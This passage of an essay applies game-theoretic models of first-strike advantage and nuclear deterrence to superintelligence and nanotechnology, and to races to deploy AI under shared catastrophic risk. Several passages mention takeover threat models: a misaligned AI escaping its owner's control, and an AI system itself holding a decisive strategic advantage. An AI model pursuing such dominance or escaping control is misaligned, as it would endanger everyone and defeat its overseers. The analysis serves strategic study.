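# First-strike advantage from a decisive technology, and how it differs from nuclear deterrence

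## What a decisive technology is, and what nuclear deterrence rests on

A decisive technology is one that would let a state disarm its rivals so quickly and thoroughly that they could not hit back. Strategists and technologists have discussed the possibility for decades. An early example was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods by machines that position individual molecules. The main example now is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in all strategically important domains. Writers on both subjects compare them with nuclear weapons, mainly by considering whether the attacked state could retaliate. When two states hold well-protected nuclear forces, whichever attacks first should expect destruction in return, whereas a state with a decisive technology could attack without expecting retaliation.

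A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's most dangerous forces before the opponent can use them. Counterforce means targeting weapons and command systems while sparing cities. A state that can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage has a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, a condition called mutual assured destruction, neither gains by attacking first. Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A disarming, or "splendid", first strike leaves the victim unable to do serious damage in return. A state that can carry one out has little to lose by attacking, but may lose a great deal if it waits and its rival acquires the same means.

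The gain from attacking first, compared with suffering the first attack, is the first-strike advantage. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War* offers a simple measure of how far it destabilises a rivalry. Let D1 be the damage that the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, and D2 the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet first strike on its forces. D1 − D2 is then the Soviet penalty for waiting. Define d1 and d2 in the same way for Soviet damage to the United States, and the instability of the balance is

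(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2).

Striking first rather than second makes little difference to either side when both forces are protected, but a large difference when both are powerful and exposed to attack. Each side then has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear, a spiral that the economist Thomas Schelling modelled as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The formula fails, though, for the imbalance a decisive technology would create. Suppose one state can disarm its rival and the rival cannot do the same. The stronger state faces a large penalty for waiting, since the rival may launch weapons that a first strike would have eliminated. The weaker state suffers much the same damage whichever side starts, so its penalty is close to zero, and so is the product of the two penalties. The result counts as "stable" even though the stronger state has a strong military reason to attack.

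### Why destructive power alone does not deter

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling saw this, rather than sheer destructiveness, as what was new about nuclear weapons. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he judged that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given time and persistence. But in the great wars of the previous century, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the people behind it. German troops in the First World War could not coerce French civilians with bayonets until they broke the Allied lines. Nuclear missiles can pass over those lines, so the losing side can still ruin the winner's cities. Winning on the battlefield therefore no longer protects a country, and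 even a state with a much weaker army can make a serious threat.

Deterrence assumes that the weapons survive a first strike. Schelling compared the situation to two gunfighters in a Western town, where each could certainly kill the other but only the slower man died. Less deadly guns might have made both more cautious, because a wounded man could have fired back. For the same reason, he thought nuclear weapons could be "ideal for starting war" if they could suddenly eliminate the enemy's ability to reply.

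Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, had already put figures on the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the crater, he reckoned the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. Cost also favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for failures and misses, the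 attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Matching the enemy's bombers and missiles one for one would not solve this, because deterrence depends on the ability to strike second.

On his account, a retaliatory force must do six things: operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The last could be as hard as the others. He calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the city had blast-resistant shelters, it would take about sixty, and if it had deep rock shelters, it might take more than a thousand.

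A retaliatory force has to clear every one of Wohlstetter's hurdles, so an attacker needs to stop it at only one. A technology might therefore disarm a country without destroying any of its warheads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several candidates, which act at different hurdles. Sensors that could find submerged submarines would expose them to attack. A "fog of war machine" producing elaborate deceptions would interfere with the decision to retaliate, and a good enough missile defence would stop the missiles launched in retaliation.

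Wohlstetter also distrusted careless claims that nuclear war would mean mutual extinction. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered. If Soviet leaders expected to lose fewer, and feared an American attack or the collapse of their alliance if they held back, they might reasonably judge a surprise attack the smaller risk. How much damage is "unacceptable" therefore depends on how bad the alternative looks to the people choosing.

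Wohlstetter feared that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. The effort to protect nuclear forces seems to have worked for the superpowers. Narang and Sagan (2022) judge in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that the size of the two arsenals, and the resources behind them, made a disarming strike practically impossible. They are much less sure about other pairs of states. China and North Korea, for instance, may not believe that their forces would survive an American attack. They also repeat Wohlstetter's warning that the measures that protect a force (alertness, dispersal, mobility) raise the risk of accidental war. States that own nuclear weapons still have to build mutual assured destruction and keep paying for it.

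### Three ways of moving first

"Winning the race" can mean finishing a technology before rivals do, deploying it first, or attacking first. Finishing or deploying first brings a first-mover advantage, which can be large even if no one ever attacks. A first-strike advantage comes only from attacking first. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and deployed its arsenal first, but never used it to attack the Soviet Union. In Wohlstetter's account, the superpowers had roughly matched technology, so neither could count on much of a first-mover advantage, but each still stood to gain from striking first if the other's forces were vulnerable.

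Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used a pair of ideas from Cold War theory to keep racing and attacking apart. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead in numbers or technology yields a significant advantage. A crisis is unstable if mobilising or attacking first does. His main example also shows how easily an arms race turns into a crisis. He imagined factories that copy themselves, perhaps in as little as fifteen minutes. Each generation doubles the stock, so a rival that starts n generations late is behind by a factor of 2ⁿ. An hour's delay means four generations, or sixteen to one, and Gubrud thought that a ratio of a few to one might be enough to assure the success of a preemptive strike. The doubling would slow once both sides ran short of matter and energy, possibly within hours. A state that started early would thus hold a winning margin for a short time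 and would know that the margin was about to shrink. (Nobody has built such factories, and Gubrud expected early versions to be slower.)

Motives for attacking also differ. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its opponent is about to attack, and preventively when it expects its opponent to become too strong later. A decisive technology gives both sides a preventive motive. The leader may want to act before its rivals catch up, and the rivals may want to wreck the leader's project before it is finished. Recent proposals to deter such projects by threatening sabotage are based on the rivals' motive.

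### What the technology would have to do

To be decisive, a technology would have to meet four conditions, each harder to satisfy than it sounds: it must act fast, its effect must be nearly complete, the lead it rests on must last, and no countermeasure can arrive in time.

The attack has to be over before the victim can decide to launch. Fast research does not guarantee a fast attack, though the AI literature sometimes conflates the two. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) argues that AI capable of research could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To convey the strain on leaders, he imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Leaders might well decide badly at that speed. But a weapon that AI designs in a week may still take months to manufacture and move into range,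 which a rival can observe. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes a related caution that the comparison with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how immediate the effects of superintelligence would be.

Gubrud noted that a missile defence must be nearly perfect because a single warhead that gets through can do unacceptable damage. The same holds for disarmament by any other means. If an attack disables 99 per cent of a thousand warheads, ten survive, which is Rovere's number again. The attack may also have to cover more than one opponent. The newsletter writer pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the attacker must incapacitate all other states' arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that persistent tracking of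 submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could weaken deterrence and set off an arms race even if no one could disarm a nuclear power outright.

The lead must last longer than it takes to build the weapons, plan the attack and persuade a government to order it. Gubrud thought that even an all-out national effort would produce a lead of a few years at most. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal.

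Countermeasures can be crude. Goldstein and Salib point out that a threatened state could spread launch authority beyond its president, or install a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that these are terrible ideas because of the risk of accidents. But some of these countermeasures might be ready before the weapon they are meant to defeat.

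The conditions also depend on the opponent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A weapon can upset the balance between states even if it falls far short of enabling domination. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, judges this lesser effect by how fast a technology advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and how directly it bears on decisions in a crisis.

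### How the idea developed

K. Eric Drexler's books of 1986 and 1992 set out the case for assemblers, the molecular machines on which nanotechnology would depend, and Gubrud worked out the military consequences. He wrote that a nation with a sufficient lead could at some point disarm all its potential rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He called such a lead implausible, but his contribution was to see that this might not matter much, since rivals would fear the possibility and race to rule it out. He also thought advanced AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas without assemblers.

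Some later writing on nanotechnology was less cautious. *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* describes a sole possessor of the technology winning a war very quickly and perhaps gaining total command of the world. Kosal, however, observed in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the promised class of weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". Much of the reasoning in the debate came from work on nanotechnology, where it has never been tested.

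Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how intelligent software would differ from past experience with nuclear weapons. He was concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which programs design their own successors so fast that people have no time to deliberate or supervise. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that one generation of technology seldom gives a decisive advantage over the generation just before it, but that during an intelligence explosion a rival only months behind could be many generations behind in weapons. A gap of that size would be far more likely to let the leader disarm nuclear-armed states safely. They noted that gaps of months or years have precedent, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The argument depends heavily on the explosion staying in one place, because if knowledge leaks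 across borders about as fast as it grows, the leader never gets many generations ahead.

Shulman and Armstrong added that developing AI is itself seriously dangerous, a problem mostly absent from the nuclear case. An AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. This could cause a shared catastrophe, one that harms the user and everyone else, whereas the rewards of being first would go to the winner. They expected the powers most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

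Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the end state a "decisive strategic advantage", now its usual name. It means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI system, and it may or may not exploit its advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the United States could in theory have made itself a "singleton", a single all-dominant power.

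Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that a lead in AI could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. Only a strategic monopoly would make a disarming first strike possible, and much of what people expect from an AI lead, such as better drones or crippling cyberattacks, might bring only subnuclear dominance. Goldstein and Salib describe what that would look like for a United States that had lost the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The winner could prevail in proxy wars, and the United States would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

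What people believe about a technology matters as well as what it can do. Geist and Lohn (2018), in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, warned that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear forces could destabilise a rivalry merely because others perceive it as capable, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. The controlling party, meaning the state, company or group that decides whether to use the technology, also has to judge the technology's own dangers, and it will act on that judgement even if it is wrong. The evidence on first-strike advantage therefore has to cover whether striking first would benefit the controlling party, whether it could work, and whether that party would think it safe.

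## Game models of when striking first pays

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, used the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into war this way. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

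A small example shows how much the payoff from striking first depends on the weapons. Two states each choose once, simultaneously, whether to wait or strike. The numbers are invented, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. Each cell gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, and its rival faces the same table.

| Disarming technology | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
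| Wait | 100 | −1000 |
| Strike | 80 | −400 |

| Secure nuclear forces | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | −1000 |
| Strike | −900 | −1000 |

With a disarming technology, peace is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. A state that is sure its rival will wait gets 100 by waiting and only 80 by striking. But mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that is sure its rival will strike gets −400 by striking and −1000 by waiting.

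Now suppose a state puts the chance of a strike by its rival at p. Waiting is worth 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p. Striking is worth 80(1 − p) − 400p, or 80 − 480p. Striking is the better choice when p is above 20/620, about 3.2 per cent, so by these payoffs a state should attack even if it is 96 per cent confident that its rival won't.

Schelling gives the general rule in a footnote. If p is the probability that the other side attacks, waiting is better as long as p/(1 − p) is smaller than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Here those losses are 20 and 600, so the threshold for p is about 3 per cent. It is low partly because victory is nearly as good as peace, and partly because a state under attack loses much less if it attacks too. If each side lost 900 instead of 400 in a mutual attack, the loss from waiting by mistake would fall from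 600 to 100 and the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent.

With secure nuclear forces, waiting is again worth 100 − 1100p, but striking is worth −900 − 100p. Waiting is better by 1000(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is below one. Even a state nearly certain of an attack does better to wait, because striking first would not spare it the retaliation.

Real nuclear forces don't fit this model so neatly. If striking first limited the damage slightly, so that mutual attack meant a loss of 950 instead of 1000, attacking would become the better choice once the chance of the other side attacking exceeded about 95 per cent. The political scientist Robert Powell examined this logic, in which a preemptive strike may look like the least bad option once war seems likely enough. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he found games that stay completely stable despite a first-strike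 advantage, and concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on that advantage.

### Whether fear can feed on itself

The example does not explain where p comes from. Schelling first tried an endless series of probabilities, starting with the chance that the rival wants war, the chance that he thinks I want it, and the chance that he thinks I think he does. He gave this up because each term needed a separate guess. Instead he gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudged payoffs or accident, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. One might expect mutual fear to multiply them.

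In Schelling's model, either the known chance of an irrational attack is high enough to justify a strike by itself, or both sides can see that it is not and have no further reason to worry. Each side receives 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks as well. In the disarming example, a known 2 per cent chance of an irrational attack would leave the peace intact, while a known 4 per cent chance would end it at once.

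Schelling did find that fear can build on itself when warning systems make errors. A system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and reducing one error makes the other more likely. A frightened state will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Schelling concluded that two sides posing equal dangers to each other might do best with no warning systems, if they could enforce an agreement to go without them. Failing that, the richer side might gain by paying to improve its rival's system. A very fast disarming attack would make this problem worse, since neither side would have long to check an alarm.

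The spiral also returns when neither side knows the other's payoffs. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, describes a game in which each side knows its own cost of attacking but not the other's, and there is a small chance that the other is a hawk who attacks regardless. Security-seekers with low costs attack because they fear the hawks. Those with higher costs then attack because they fear the low-cost security-seekers, and so on up the scale of costs.

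The disarming example shows that small doubts about a rival can be enough to cause a strike. Suppose each state sees a 2 per cent chance that its rival is a hawk, which is below the threshold for striking, and a 3 per cent chance that its rival is an ordinary state that values a successful strike at 92 instead of 80. The threshold for such a rival is 8/608, or about 1.3 per cent, so the 2 per cent chance of facing a hawk is enough to make it strike. The total chance of attack is then 5 per cent, which is above the threshold for every other state, so they should strike too.

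Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubted that fear alone could start a war between two states that both prefer peace. They only need to agree to wait, and he thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to do so. But a state planning to attack also wants its rival to wait, because it then gets 80 instead of −400, so it will promise peace as readily as an honest state would. Baliga and Sjöström report models in which costly signals, or even plain talk, help, though they find that in general only a binding treaty avoids the trap. Fearon's optimism seems reasonable when the threshold is near 50 per cent and modest reassurance is enough, but at 3 per cent, talk would have to remove almost all doubt.

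### How first-strike advantages squeeze out bargains

Fearon started from a different puzzle, which was why two sides fail to find a settlement and go to war. War destroys things of value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a settlement would give A a share x. Fighting lowers A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first, and with a lower probability p_s if B does. A will keep the peace only if x is more than p_f − c_A, and B only if x is less than p_s + c_B, so a lasting settlement must give A a share between these two values.

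Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, are dividing a prize, and war would inflict losses on each worth a tenth of it. If it makes no difference who attacks first, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 will hold. If the attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, and at 60 per cent it disappears. A disarming technology would push the attacker's chance of winning close to 100 per cent. No settlement would then hold unless the two sides' combined losses from war were about as large as the whole prize. Secure nuclear forces easily meet that condition because they make those losses many times larger than what most disputes are about, so almost any division is better than fighting.

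Fearon compared states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. In the disarming example, by contrast, peace is worth more than victory. If victory there were worth 120, more than peace, striking would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and reassurance would be useless. Repeated dealings wouldn't help either, because the loser might not survive to punish the attacker. Which game a decisive technology creates therefore depends on whether the party controlling it values domination more than a secure peace.

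He did not think the extreme case was common. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages aggravate other causes of war by leaving less room for agreement. This argument is good for familiar weapons but weaker for a technology that arrives suddenly, since states would have no record of living with it peacefully.

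Offensive weapons can also discourage war. Fearon pointed out that if they make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care above all about survival may find fighting less attractive.

### The promise a future winner cannot make

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rising state would promise moderate terms in return for being left alone, but it will have an incentive to demand more once it has the power to do so. Both sides can foresee this, so the bargain can fail even if neither is greedy or mistaken about the other.

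Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. The rising state can offer its rival, at most, the whole prize today plus whatever it can credibly leave the rival later. If that is worth less than what the rival expects from fighting now, the rival fights. Put another way, war follows when the shift in power during one round of bargaining is larger than the surplus that peace preserves. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize and Δ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning. For patient states the condition is roughly

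Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make striking first worthwhile, but if war destroys half, even a shift of 100 points is not enough.

The condition applies to each round separately, so slow deployment can prevent a war. A 60-point shift in a single round would lead to war in the first of these cases. If the same shift is spread evenly over three rounds, each round brings a shift of only 20 points, and the rising state can concede enough each time to keep its rival from attacking. The months it takes to manufacture a weapon and move it into place therefore help diplomats, but they also give a frightened rival more time to act.

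Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating today gives its rival the chance to strike tomorrow. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), the bargain fails once attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with being attacked.

The case in which war destroys half the prize offers limited reassurance, because Powell's formula assumes that war is equally destructive before and after the shift. A disarming technology would let its owner fight a later war with little loss, so the rival could not count on keeping anything. Powell's more general condition then reduces to whether fighting now is worth more to the rival than holding the whole prize for a single round. A war that left the rival even a small lasting share might meet that condition, but a nuclear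 war that ruined the rival would not.

The payoffs in the first table also show when a preventive strike is better for the leader than waiting. Suppose only the leader has the disarming technology. If it strikes now, it gets 80. If it waits, it gets 100, unless the rival catches up and strikes, in which case it gets −1000. Striking is better if the chance of the rival catching up and striking is above 20/1100, or about 1.8 per cent. This threshold is lower than in the two-sided game because a strike now removes the danger completely, whereas a state that strikes in the two-sided game may still be attacked. One-sided possession therefore gives the leader less reason to wait, even though it looked stable on the Cold War measure of instability.

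Recent writing about AI relies heavily on these arguments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds a difficulty that the standard models omit because they treat a state's aims as fixed. Rivals who believe that a leading state's present government means them no harm may still expect overwhelming power, or a new government, to change the state's aims. The paper also argues that uncertainty makes promises of restraint easier to believe. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states, and so may need only partial reassurance.

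### Nuclear rivalry as a contest in risk

Schelling argued that even if secure forces make a deliberate attack senseless, nuclear states can still threaten to lose control. A man who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is not believable, but he becomes more believable if he starts rocking the boat. Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that neither side fully controls. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, on which either side may slip and drag the other down. He devoted a chapter of *Arms and Influence* to this manipulation of risk.

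Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, made the idea precise. Let w be the value of prevailing in a crisis, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of a nuclear disaster. A state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster that it would accept in order to prevail:

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

If w and s are 50 and d is 1000, the state would run a risk of up to 9.5 per cent. Powell compares the crisis to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both sides run the risk that has built up by the time the loser gives way. When both know who is more resolute, no crisis occurs, because the less resolute side would run a risk and still lose. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, the risk usually stays well below the most a state would accept. In one of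 Powell's examples, a state prepared to accept 10 per cent ends up running a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

A disarming technology would lower d, the holder's loss in a disaster. If d fell by half, to 500, the same state's resolve would nearly double, to about 18 per cent. If d fell to 50, losing control would be no worse than backing down, and resolve would reach 100 per cent. A rival that understood this should then give way at the start. The intermediate cases are more dangerous. Powell found that a national missile defence, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the United States would press harder in a crisis. This would happen even if Washington judged the quality of its defences correctly.

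Later models include conventional forces again. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, includes a trade-off between power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolute. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, points out that the longer a conventional war lasts, the more chances it has to go nuclear by accident. In his model, the probability that a war goes nuclear is n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))), where n is the rate of nuclear accidents, α sets how fast wars end by conventional means, and p is the defender's chance of winning. If n and α are equal, this probability is 20 per cent when the sides are evenly matched and about 8 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Nuclear risk can therefore push states towards quick, overwhelming action, which is how Schram reads the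 Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956. He leaves for later research cases in which a heavier first blow itself makes escalation more likely, as an attempt to disarm a nuclear power surely would.

### Strikes that might fail and weapons that rivals cannot see

The two payoff tables describe a strike that always disarms the rival and one that never does. Any real strike would fall between these extremes, so suppose it works with probability q. The payoffs are those for a disarming technology if the strike works and those for secure nuclear forces if it fails.

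| Chance that the strike disarms | Value of striking a waiting rival | Chance of attack by the rival above which striking is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 3% |
| 99% | 70 | 5% |
| 95% | 31 | 11% |
| 90% | −18 | 18% |
| 80% | −116 | 31% |
| 50% | −410 | 63% |

A one-in-ten chance of failure raises the threshold more than fivefold. It also restrains a state that wants domination for its own sake. If such a state values victory at 150, compared with 100 for peace, it should still leave a peaceful rival alone unless its strike is more than about 95 per cent likely to work. (A failure here means only retaliation. A shared catastrophe would need a further entry in the tables.)

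Schelling concluded from a similar calculation that a state can benefit from being visibly worse at surprise attack. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

These figures are compatible with Powell's finding that partial protection is dangerous, because the two calculations concern different decisions. An unreliable strike is a poor reason to start a war deliberately, but having one can make a state bolder in a crisis that neither side intends to turn into a war. Much of the danger from a partly working technology probably comes from such crises.

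Both tables also assume that each side knows what the other can do. If one side's capability is secret, the fear is no longer reciprocal, since a rival that does not know it is vulnerable has no reason to rush. But secrecy also removes the chance of a bargain. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they conceded little. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. The owner of a secret way to find submarines or disable launch systems would face the same problem, because a rival that learned of the weakness could start repairing it at once.

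Baliga and Sjöström report the more general result that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states are uncertain about each other's military strength, even if treaties are binding and striking first gives no advantage. A strong state has to get better terms than a weak one, so weak states would all claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war.

Most of these models also treat each state as a single actor. Schelling noted that if a group decides by vote, and its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, the chance of a majority for war rises with the perceived threat. Two governments can then increase each other's fear even if every voter is rational. Powell describes wars that arise because factions within a country cannot commit to sharing power, and that would not happen if the country were a single actor. McDermott and a co-author argue in *International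 Security* that differences in leaders' risk tolerance and emotional self-control affect how brinkmanship plays out.

Finally, leaders act on what they believe the payoffs to be. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon judges that artificial general intelligence will not make a reliable splendid first strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, shares Geist and Lohn's concern with what leaders believe, and the table above shows how much a false belief could matter. A government whose strike would work half the time should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. If it wrongly believes the strike is 99 per cent reliable, it will see reason to strike first even when it puts the chance of an attack at only 5 per cent.

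## Game models in which a failure harms everyone

None of the games so far included a catastrophe that harms everyone, such as a superintelligent system escaping its owner's control. In several models of technology races, a larger catastrophe makes states more careful, as one would expect. In another model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, and a small change to the assumptions makes a state that fears the catastrophe hurry.

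Strictly speaking, these models concern first-mover advantage. But in most of them the first state to deploy gains a large and lasting lead, which in the extreme case has much the same result as a disarming first strike.

### How the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence. In the starkest version, whoever deploys first takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the damage a catastrophe would do to each state, and π the chance that the system turns out safe. A state that deploys first expects

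πV − (1 − π)D − I.

A state that waits while its rival deploys expects

−(1 − π)D.

The waiting state neither spends nor wins anything, but it still suffers the catastrophe. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's gives πV − I, which does not include D. A state therefore prefers deploying to being beaten whenever V exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

That doesn't make deployment a good bet. The leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above

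(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 100. A state will then deploy for any prize worth more than 2, although the prize would have to be worth 102 to justify the risk. If the prize is worth 10, deploying first is worth −46 and being beaten is worth −50, so each state rushes to deploy first, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Its width is the higher threshold minus the lower, or (1 − π)D/π, so it exists whenever D is above zero and widens as D grows. With D at 1,000, the upper threshold would be 1,002 and the lower would still be 2. When the loser keeps a share S of the prize, less than half, the region exists if D is greater than SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). (Tan's printed condition wrongly includes V, and his formula for the region's growth has the wrong sign, but the argument still holds when both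 are corrected.) A planner who cared about both states would count D twice and, with D at 100, wait for a prize of 202.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's forces. A state that waits keeps the peace and gets 0, so it strikes only if it expects a payoff above 0. The prize must therefore exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is also the threshold above which deploying AI is worth its risk. With the same numbers, a nuclear state holds back until the prize reaches 102, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

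### A rival who might hold back

However, Tan's comparison assumes that a nuclear rival stays at peace if left alone, while an AI rival deploys whatever the other state does. If a nuclear rival were certain to attack, D could drop out of the nuclear case too. With the secure nuclear forces described earlier, a state whose rival strikes loses 1,000 whether or not it strikes too. If an AI rival would hold back for as long as the other state did, waiting would be worth 0 and D would count in full.

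Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if V is above

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize above which deploying is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 99% | 3 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only in the top row. In the 90 per cent row, the one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold sixfold, to 12, and makes it depend on D. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold would be 102.

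For any prize between 2 and 102, a state should deploy if it is sure its rival will, and wait if it is sure its rival won't. Both states deploying and both waiting are equilibria, so the suicide region is a problem of trust. Tan defends his assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, which makes the opponent's acceleration the default. That may be true of how states develop AI, but r is the chance that a government switches its system on, and a government that hurries to build a system might still hesitate to use it.

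Tan's threshold compares leading and following at the same moment, with the same π, although he assumes that research improves safety, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy in a year, and research in that time would raise π from 0.5 to 0.6. Waiting is then worth −40 instead of −50, and the threshold rises from 2 to 22. A state can therefore have good reason to wait even if it cannot stop its rival, provided the rival uses the time to make its system safer.

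This also weakens Tan's conclusion that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That would be right if the warning shot only raised D and left r at 100 per cent. But it might also persuade each state that the other is now less likely to deploy, or that π is lower than it had thought. If π fell to 0.1, even Tan's lower threshold would rise from 2 to 10.

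### Believing oneself the safer party

Tan's model gives a more worrying result when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Write π_self and π_rival for the two chances of safe success, as that state sees them. If the rival is certain to deploy, going first is better when

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival) > 0.

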